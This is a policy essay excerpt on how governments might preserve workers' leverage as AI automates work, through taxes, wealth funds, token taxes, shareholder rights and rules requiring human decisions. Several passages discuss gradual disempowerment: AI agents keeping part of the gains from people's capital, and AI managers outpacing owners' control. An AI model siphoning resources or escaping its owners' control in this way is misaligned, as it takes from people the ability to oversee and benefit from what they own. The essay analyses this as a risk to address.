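When the machine costs 60, it is 15 cheaper than the worker, so a firm will choose it under any equal tax. The government can still save the job by taxing the machine much more heavily, as in the last row, but society then uses 75 worth of resources on work that could be done with 60.

Removing the tax gap therefore changes the firm's choice only while the machine costs between 75 and 95. If machines get 3% cheaper each year, the price takes nearly eight years to fall through that range, which is long enough for many workers to retrain or retire. If the price falls by 20% a year, it takes about one year. Equal taxation is worth having either way, since it stops firms from buying machines that waste resources, but it may not protect jobs from AI for long. The government would also have to replace the lost revenue.

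### Grants and public purchasing

Research grants lower the cost of some projects, and a promise to buy gives developers a customer. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024. Acemoglu and colleagues would use some of that money to study how AI can support good decisions and learning instead of undermining them. Korinek and Stiglitz want governments to consider the likely effect on workers before funding a project. According to EIG's *AI*, an essay sceptical of steering, no official who reviews grant applications currently asks about demand for labour.

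Public purchasing gives governments much more influence. In the United States, government insurance programmes paid for 43% of the $4.9 trillion spent on health care in 2023. Government money has already been used to change how hospitals work. A 2009 law paid hospitals to adopt electronic records and penalised those that didn't, and the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10% to nearly all in under a decade. Medicare could similarly pay well for visits to a nurse practitioner who uses an AI tool. That would give clinics a reason to hire nurses and developers a reason to build tools that nurses like using. The government might still pay for a bad tool, which would be expensive to replace once thousands of clinics had bought it.

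Acemoglu and colleagues suggest prize competitions instead of contracts with a fixed specification, so that officials don't have to guess which design will work. They admit that most publicly funded entrants would fail and that this might be politically unacceptable in the United States.

### Benchmarks for people working with AI

Developers compete on benchmarks, and most benchmarks test an AI system on its own. Suppose system A gets 80% of cases right alone and 82% with a nurse, while system B gets 70% alone and 90% with a nurse. A standard benchmark would rank A first, although a clinic that employs nurses should buy B. If a respected benchmark included the scores with a nurse, B's developer could advertise the result, and A's developer would have to work on how its system explains its answers.

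The published results should also include what the nurse and each system score alone. Otherwise a very capable system could earn a high joint score with a partner who just agreed with it. Testing people costs far more than running a model through a set of questions. The results depend on who takes part and how well they know the tool, and might be out of date when the next model appears a few months later.

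### Giving workers a say

Workers often know which parts of a job a machine could usefully take over, and they have an interest in not becoming replaceable. Korinek and Stiglitz expect that unions and works councils with a right to take part in decisions will favour technology that benefits their members. In Germany, employees elect works councils, which negotiate agreements with management for their own workplace, according to Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*. An employer who needs the council's agreement has to consider the consequences of a dispute when choosing software.

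Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners with disabilities through their tasks and checks the results. Amazon uses its Flex app to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology is not very different, but they think Empowerment Companion supports workers' independence while Flex reduces it. It would be hard to design a tax or research grant that distinguishes between such products, but the people who use them every day can tell them apart.

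A works council represents people who already have jobs, so the young Americans who are missing out on jobs in occupations exposed to AI would have no vote in it. Current workers may also resist tools that would help others. The American Medical Association has for decades opposed letting nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do.

### Decisions only a person may make

A law can reserve certain decisions, such as refusing parole, for people. Developers then can't sell a system that replaces the parole board, only one that helps it. This is the most direct of the instruments, and it keeps working however cheap AI becomes.

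A law that reserves decisions for people is also easy to satisfy on paper. Given the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe, a board member who approves forty recommendations in a morning may obey the law without deciding anything. The reserved job can then become make-work. Suppose AI alone misreads 4% of scans, while a radiologist using the AI misreads 6%. Reserving 10,000 scans for radiologists would cause 200 extra errors, which is hard to justify as a way to keep radiologists employed.

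Parole is different, because a prisoner may reasonably want to argue with someone who has to answer for the decision, even if software predicts reoffending more accurately. A legislature could separate the two cases by giving each rule that requires a person an expiry date, so its defenders would regularly have to show what the person adds.

Some decisions can be reserved for people while more kinds of workers are allowed to make them. Acemoglu and colleagues want looser licensing, so that a nurse with good tools can do some of a doctor's work. A law could allow that and still forbid AI from prescribing drugs on its own.

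### People with AI against AI alone

People improve on AI's work in some tasks but not others. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatoq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do badly at decisions, such as diagnosing patients, and better at creating content. Working together also helped when the people were better than the AI at the task, but when the AI was better, people usually made its results worse.

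In a 2025 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients described on paper. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who couldn't, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. In another study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave descriptions of medical problems to about 1,300 members of the public in Britain. Chatbots given the full description named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people who consulted the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, partly because they left important details out of what they told the chatbots.

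In August 2026, agents doing research at OpenAI still needed people's help with many of the longer tasks they completed. But Anthropic's automated check for risky commands did far better than human testers.

Some of these results reflect poor design. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025), David Autor and James Manyika discuss CheXpert, a system for reading chest X-rays. A radiologist who disagreed with it could only accept its estimate or keep her own view. Autor and Manyika argue that a system built for collaboration might have led to a diagnosis that neither she nor CheXpert had considered.

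Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI will usually be better as a collaborator, because an automated system has to be nearly flawless, while a tool that assists a person, such as a stethoscope, can be useful without being infallible. This argument is good for a system that fails half the time, but it weakens as failures become rarer, as they did for OpenAI's agents during 2026. The medical trials also used models that are now well out of date, so AI alone would probably do better today.

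### Guessing which technology will help

EIG's essay calls steering AI both very difficult and risky. It is difficult partly because the same invention can help some workers and displace others, and it may take decades to see who gained. AT&T's mechanical switches eliminated most telephone operators' jobs, which had been among the most common for young American women. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that later generations of young women were just as likely to have work, often in offices and restaurants, but the operators themselves were more likely to end up in worse-paid jobs or with no job. An official deciding in 1920 whether to support the switches would have had to predict both outcomes.

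Employers can also change how they use a tool. Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, observe that most organisations use AI to speed up tasks within workflows designed before AI existed. To the usual stages of augmentation and automation, they add reconstruction, in which the workflow itself is redesigned. For example, a tool that helps an insurance clerk fill in forms augments the clerk's work, but the clerk no longer needs that help if the insurer redesigns the process to work without forms.

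This objection applies most to grants and purchases that require officials to back a particular design. Equal taxes don't require such a forecast, and a works council can object when the insurer announces the redesign.

### Whether full automation is coming anyway

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the entire economy, argues in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that steering AI can't work for long. The paper compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not redirect it. Inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day.

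They accept that countries have restricted nuclear power but point out that coal and gas could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them. They think full automation has no substitute either, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without anyone present.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who helped write *The Intelligence Curse*, replies that people do choose which technologies to develop first. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. His best example is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with coal on price. He also notes that Mechanize's essay ends by advertising for software engineers, which would be unnecessary if the outcome didn't depend on anyone's choices. Drago has an interest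 too, as a co-founder of Workshop Labs.

Renewable energy shows that subsidies can make an alternative competitive, but solar panels and coal plants sell the same electricity. If a customer only wants a clean room, a tool that needs an operator can't match a robot that works on its own. The two sides are closer on what is possible than they sound. Drago claims only that people could stay competitive "for a long time", and Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology. But Barnett and colleagues think delay would be a mistake, because automation would bring cures and abundance sooner.

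Supporters of steering also disagree about how much time it has to work. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil (2026) places Acemoglu and Narayanan among the "patient", who expect AI's limitations and slow adoption to hold it back, and Korinek among the "alarmed", who expect AI to do many work tasks reliably within five to ten years. Korinek wants to steer AI now to gain time to build institutions that can support people without jobs. If he is right about the pace, even a few years' delay would be useful. For Acemoglu and Narayanan, steering could shape work for decades.

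Barnett and colleagues add that a country which chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall behind. Whether it does depends on how it steers AI. In the tax example, a country that evens out its taxes while the machine costs 85 gains 10 on every job it keeps, so it doesn't fall behind rivals that leave their taxes uneven. Once the machine costs 60, the country loses 15 on every job it protects, and a rival that automates those jobs can spend the savings on more machines.

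## Income, ownership and rights that do not depend on work

When protecting a job costs more than the job is worth, a government can let a machine do the work and pay the worker anyway. The payment could replace the worker's wage, but not the influence that came from being able to stop working. If the surveyor, whose inspections are now worth $2 an hour, gets a comfortable income from the state, she will want to know how large it is and what she could do if somebody tried to cut it.

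### Paying people directly

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes that the US government take different measures at each of three levels of unemployment.

| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Training grants, wage insurance, looser licensing, incentives to keep staff, wider access to investment accounts |
| About 10% | Larger unemployment benefits, help for particular industries, relief for basic needs, incentives to replace workers gradually |
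| Unprecedented | New taxes to fund a basic income, public wealth funds or shared equity |

The unemployment rate is an imperfect trigger because it can fall when people stop looking for work, as it did in the United States in the year to November 2026. Anthropic accepts that governments should also watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income.

In April, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas it describes as early and exploratory. They include safety nets that start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). An automatic start would help people politically as well as financially, because they wouldn't have to win a vote just after losing their jobs, and anyone who wanted to stop the payments would have to change the law.

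A government that pays everyone can't raise most of the money from wages if wages have collapsed. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood calculate the most it could raise by taxing labour, as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% to 18% of output as α rises from 40% to 80%. This is why Amodei would fund a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (his essay, not his company's proposals of the same title). OpenAI's paper also suggests relying more on capital taxes.

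A basic income gives people some leverage over employers, since someone who can already pay the rent can refuse a bad job or stay on strike for longer, but it gives them no leverage over the government that pays it.

### A fund that owns a fifth of all capital

A public wealth fund owns shares and other assets for the whole population and can pay everyone part of the income. The payment per person is

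national income × capital share × fund's share of capital / population

If national income is $30 trillion, 80% of it goes to owners of capital, and a fund owns 20% of capital, the fund earns $4.8 trillion a year. Divided among 340 million people, that is about $14,100 each, or $56,500 for a family of four.

| Change to one assumption | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|
| No change | $14,100 |
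| National income is $20 trillion | $9,400 |
| National income is $60 trillion | $28,200 |
| Capital share is 40% | $7,100 |
| Capital share is 95% | $16,800 |
| Fund owns 5% of capital | $3,500 |
| Fund owns 50% of capital | $35,300 |
| Population is 400 million | $12,000 |
| Fund reinvests a third of its income | $9,400 |

Further automation alone doesn't raise the payment much, because the capital share is already 80% and can't go above 100%. The payment depends far more on how fast the economy grows and how much of it the fund owns. Small errors also compound, so if national income, the capital share and the fund's holding were each 10% lower than expected, people would get $10,300.

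Owning a fifth of all capital would be difficult. Capital income includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves and the profits of family businesses, so the fund would need to own well over a fifth of large companies. A 20% tax on all capital income would raise the same $4.8 trillion without the government owning anything. But the fund could vote its shares and would gain if their value rose.

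The most ambitious fund before Congress, which Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026, would be much smaller. His bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax, with a threshold of $200 million in annual sales (Fortune, 2026). His office estimates that a 5% annual dividend from the $7 trillion fund would pay everyone just over $1,000 (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying everyone $14,100 at the same rate would take a $96 trillion fund, nearly 14 times as large. Companies that spend everything they earn on data centres may also have no dividend to pay.

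OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested that each leading AI company give a fund a 5% stake, according to the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. At the valuations Sanders uses, the fund would pay each American about $100 a year. The Fulcrum objects that a single contribution would eventually run out, and proposes a permanent fund that the government would build by selling ten-year bonds and investing the proceeds.

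Whatever its size, the payment is only as secure as the law that protects it. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's oil fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a large deficit, vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto because the constitution protected the fund but not the dividend. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but the legislature kept paying less than the old formula required. Governments would be more tempted to cut a payment of $14,100 during a deficit, though people who lived on it would also defend it harder.

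### Who votes the fund's shares

Sanders wants the fund to give the public a say as well as an income. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

This would be real leverage over the companies, but the commission would hold it on the public's behalf. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* calls that influence "sweeping". A president with a friendly Senate could gradually fill the commission with allies, and the same people would then influence both the government and its largest source of income. Electing some members directly, or giving members long terms that end in different years, would make this harder.

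A government that owns half of an industry also has a reason to regulate it lightly. If a safety rule reduced AI companies' payouts to shareholders by $100 billion, the government's fund would lose $50 billion, or about $147 per citizen, so voters might oppose the rule too. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want a state shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. But Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public stakes.

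Public ownership of AI companies has support beyond the left. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reports that Donald Trump, whose administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, planned to discuss public stakes with AI companies in June, although no legal mechanism existed. In a survey described in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% of respondents supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund.

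### Shares and compute that people own themselves

A government can stop a yearly payment more easily than it can take property a person owns, because taking property usually requires it to show a public purpose and pay compensation. Anthropic proposes opening existing tax-favoured investment accounts to more Americans and letting those accounts hold stakes in AI companies as well as index funds. At a 5% return, someone would need about $282,000 in such an account to receive $14,100 a year.

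People can also sell what they own. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply because they needed money. A few very rich men ended up owning much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, but people then couldn't sell their shares in an emergency.

The starting shares of wealth matter even more if nobody can earn a fortune later. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses the argument that once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, all wealth will grow at the same rate. Someone who starts with a hundred times as much as her neighbour would then keep that advantage forever.

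Governments could instead give people rights to compute, which they could use or rent out. These rights resemble labour more closely, because owners could in principle go on strike by refusing to rent out their compute. But workers can withhold their own labour directly, while the compute stays in somebody else's data centre. The strike would work only if the operator couldn't run the machines without the owners' permission and millions of owners acted together.

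### Taxing tokens

Most countries have no leading AI company to own. Some could build up their own computing industry. In *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), the British MP Liam Byrne proposes a public "National AI Dividend Fund" that would help do this and share the proceeds. Other countries could tax AI where people use it.

Companies often charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes. In the March 2026 paper *Position*, Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez of Oxford propose a percentage tax on that charge. At a 10% rate, an AI company would owe 10 cents on $1 of tokens. Argentina could collect the tax on sales to customers there even if the model runs in Virginia. Companies with revenue below a threshold would pay nothing.

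The cloud company whose computers run the model would calculate the tax and report it to the government. It has its own records of use, which matters because an AI company could declare too few tokens, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or leave out the hidden tokens a model produces while reasoning. The audit has three stages:

1. The cloud company tries to verify the number of tokens without looking inside the model.
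2. If that fails, the AI company pays a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway uses standard values in taxing oil.
3. If that also fails, the AI company has to show an outside auditor how its model produces text.

Irwin and colleagues admit that only the third stage would work today, and companies would resist that stage most because it exposes their trade secrets. The system is also weaker where one company both makes the model and owns the cloud, because the company would be checking itself. A firm that runs a freely available model on its own machines would bypass the cloud company. For that case, they suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware monitoring, both of which need more research.

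The tax itself has two problems. First, to avoid discouraging investment, it applies only to final consumers and exempts what businesses buy to produce something else. An accountancy firm that replaces its staff with agents would therefore pay no tax on those agents' tokens, although the paper presents the tax as a way to remove the incentive to replace workers. Second, if the tax is a percentage of the price, it brings in less whenever competition lowers that price. Irwin and colleagues prefer it to a tax on computation because better algorithms wouldn't reduce the revenue, but that is true only of a fixed charge per token.

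The tax couldn't pay for a large basic income by itself either. At a 10% rate, raising $4.8 trillion would require $48 trillion in taxable sales, more than the national income in the fund example. Even paying $1,000 a person would require $3.4 trillion in taxable sales.

The paper proposes putting the tax into law before governments lose their reason to look after citizens, but phasing it in only when AI profits become very large. Passing it early makes sense because workers still have leverage now, and a tax is usually easier to keep than to introduce. Small countries may need to act together, since the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. Because the revenue goes to the government, a government that collects plenty of it would need its workers even less, so a law that gives citizens a share of the money should pass at the same time.

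### Whether owners stay in charge

Funds and personal shares can replace leverage only if owners control what they own. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people would lose that control even if they owned all the capital at the start and nobody used force. He compares them to the landowning aristocrats of the 18th century, who had most of the capital and ran the government when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years, the aristocrats had lost most of their power, peacefully in many countries.

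Millidge gives several reasons why owning land didn't guarantee aristocrats a share of industrial wealth. The most valuable capital changed from land to factories. Aristocrats couldn't simply invest in everything, because much of the growth came from new firms that outsiders couldn't easily buy into or that needed little outside money. A landlord also knew what a field would yield and could take nearly all the surplus as rent, but he didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain. AI agents could build up capital of their own in the same way.

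Even small leaks compound. Suppose people own everything at first, but AI agents keep part of the gains from people's capital and reinvest it at the same rate of return. These are the results after the economy has doubled in size ten times:

| Part of the gains people keep | People's share of all wealth | People's wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,024 times |
| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
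| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

Millidge thinks established owners have probably kept less than half of new value. He therefore expects people to live better than they do now, even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero.

The comparison with aristocrats is incomplete, however, because the factory owners who overtook them were also people. Changes in capital and missed investments explain how some people lose out to others, but humanity as a whole loses its wealth only if AI systems can own things, which the law doesn't now allow.

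His last reason applies even if AI owns nothing. Managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know even more and act faster, so people could lose control of their companies long before they lost their shares.

Some commenters on the forum version of the essay pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the families that survived and leaves out, for example, the French royal family. The heirs' example is reassuring about income but not about power, since few of them govern anything.

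A better reply is that AI managers might faithfully serve their owners. One reader compares this to an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats had their own share of industrialists and workers, who were devoted to making them richer. That would answer Millidge's point about managers, but it assumes a solution to alignment that developers have not demonstrated. It also protects only people who own capital, and Tom Davidson, whose *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends a similar view, notes that by default only a small fraction of people would.

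### Constitutions and shareholder votes

A constitution could protect people's shares from confiscation, as Alaska's protects its fund, and could protect the payment too. But this wouldn't prevent the dilution Millidge describes, because an owner's share can shrink without anyone taking anything. To prevent that, the constitution would have to give the public a share of new companies as they appeared. In the 1970s the Swedish trade union economist Rudolf Meidner proposed something similar. Each year, large firms would issue new shares worth 20% of their profits to funds that workers controlled. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, and a new government abolished it less than a decade later. A constitutional rule would be harder to repeal, though it would still depend on the government obeying the courts.

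Spreading shares among millions of people makes confiscation politically riskier for a government, because nearly every voter would lose money. It also weakens the owners in dealing with managers, because someone with one share in 340 million has little reason to read the accounts. A public fund can vote its shares as a block, but a government can capture it by replacing a few officials.

Shareholders have other rights, such as electing directors and suing managers who cheat them, but a company can limit their votes when it sells the shares. An October 2026 Fortune article, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic's filing to go public, dated October 26, sets out a structure that gives public shareholders almost no control. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold its stock, elects a majority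 of the board. On almost everything else, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a holding company carries 50.1% of the vote, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

A fund like Sanders's could therefore own half of Anthropic and have little say unless the law also changed the voting rules. Still, trustees who don't profit from the stock may find it easier to put safety first, and Amodei presents the Trust as one way to hold AI companies to account. The Trust also shows that a company can give control to people who own none of it. A legislature could do the same for the public by creating a special share that lets elected trustees block certain decisions. The Trust's power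 has no end date but can be amended, so the public's share would need powers that the company couldn't change alone.

### Companies that AI agents run

Millidge himself proposes preventing AI populations from reproducing, trading and supporting themselves independently. He would allow agents that follow human instructions over short periods, but leave long-term planning to people. He sees little commercial reason to build independent agents. Some of his readers disagree, arguing that an employee who can work towards a distant goal is worth more than one who can't.

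Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, would instead let AI agents run companies. An agent can copy itself, split up, merge with others and vanish, so a court may not be able to tell which AI caused some harm or who was responsible for it. To solve this, they propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI agents manage but identifiable people must own. It can own property, make contracts and face lawsuits.

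The owner gives an AI manager a digital certificate, and the manager can grant limited permissions to other agents. The law recognises a contract or payment as the A-corp's only if it bears the certificate. An investigator can therefore trace any such contract or payment to the A-corp and its owner. Businesses dealing with agents would have to check the agents' credentials, and could share liability if they didn't.

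The A-corp also holds the money and compute its agents need. If it breaks the law, a court can take some of these away, which gives the agents a reason to obey even if they don't care about the law. The agents also have a reason to share control only with agents that share their goals, since a disloyal one could waste the A-corp's resources. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to run out of money, and the remaining ones to have consistent goals and respond to legal penalties.

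They anticipate the objection that successful A-corps would hasten gradual disempowerment by putting AI in charge of much of the economy. They reply that AI will become a large part of the economy in any case, and that without A-corps the returns may go to a few AI companies. A government could tax A-corps and give the money to displaced workers or to everyone. Such taxes might do less economic harm than taxes on people, because an AI may not work less when taxed. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only after it had built a record of good behaviour.

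Those are real advantages, and a register of A-corps would also help to collect token taxes from firms that run their own models, since their agents would need certificates to do business. But the answer relies on voters still being able to force a government to act, and people who worry about gradual disempowerment fear that voters will lose that ability. Arbel and colleagues also say that an owner might rationally pay the AI managers "salaries" by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals, which is a version of Millidge's leak. A law requiring owners to approve such payments would slow the leak, though an owner who depended on the managers' work might approve whatever they asked for.

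### Spreading AI capability

Drago and Laine think that people need power, not only money. In The Intelligence Curse, they warn against relying on any arrangement "where you have no power", even in a very rich society, because neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. They also reject trusting a single actor with AI, since nobody could correct it if it were corrupt. AI might eventually help societies coordinate well enough to escape such competition, but they expect it to replace workers first.

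They therefore want engineers to favour technologies that keep ordinary people economically relevant, improve institutions, guard against catastrophes and prevent anyone from monopolising AGI. This is meant to let people challenge established companies and rulers even after AGI arrives. For example, a surveyor with her own capable AI might start a business instead of waiting for a payment.

This is the only one of these proposals meant to preserve people's economic leverage directly, but it is least reliable where AI can do everything. If the surveyor's AI could run the business without her, customers would be paying for the AI and its compute, and a large company could probably supply both more cheaply. She might still benefit from an AI that nobody else could switch off, because she could use it to organise, investigate and defend herself. Wide access is also risky, because criminals can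 attack a company with the same AI that helps people challenge a powerful one.

### People who can refuse an order

Governments have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and laws could preserve some of that need. A president who orders 10,000 soldiers to clear protesters from a square will fail if enough soldiers refuse. With drones, the president might need only 50 operators, and could choose them for their loyalty. The law would have to require that many people, from many parts of society, be involved. Requiring a human to approve each use of force wouldn't be enough, because the same 50 people could approve everything.

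Amodei would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, by the police as well as the army, but accepts that democracies may need them against foreign enemies. The systems directing these weapons would have to respond to courts, legislatures and senior officers instead of blindly obeying whoever gave the order. A court or legal panel might have an off-switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority.

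A domestic ban alone would be weak protection, since a government willing to break the law could turn weapons meant for use abroad on its own people. That makes the off-switch more important, but it would work only if judges learned of the order in time and no general could disconnect the switch. An enemy who stole the codes could also disarm the country. Splitting the codes among several courts would reduce that risk but make the switch slower to use in an emergency.

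In courts and offices, a useful rule might let AI grant things but allow only a person to refuse them or take them away. If AI agents in a benefits office approved nine claims in ten and passed the rest to five human reviewers, the reviewers would have 200 cases a day, as many as they can handle. A government that wanted to cut off a million political opponents would then need many officials to sign the orders, and some would refuse or tell the newspapers. The rule would cost money, because nobody would check the approvals and some wrongful claims would be paid. It also wouldn't stop a legislature from cutting everyone's payment in a single vote.

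### Advisers for individual citizens

People also need to be able to challenge a decision after an official has signed it. Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. A claimant whose payment stopped could then use it to find the relevant law, check the office's calculation and prepare an appeal without paying a lawyer.

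A right to an equally capable model may not be enough. If the government runs its model on a case for a week and the claimant can afford only ten minutes, the government will still have a large advantage, so the right would have to cover compute as well. The adviser must also work for the claimant. It might give up too easily on a good case if the government could instruct it or if its developer wanted government contracts. Lawyers owe their clients loyalty and confidentiality, and the law could impose similar duties on the companies that provide advisers.

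AI advisers could help before a dispute begins, by explaining how a long bill would affect a voter's income or warning small shareholders about a change in voting rights. They would be most useful while people could still act on what they learned through courts and elections. They would also have to stay available to people in conflict with the state. A citizen using one of Anthropic's best models to challenge the US government in June 2026 would have lost access to it on that government's order.
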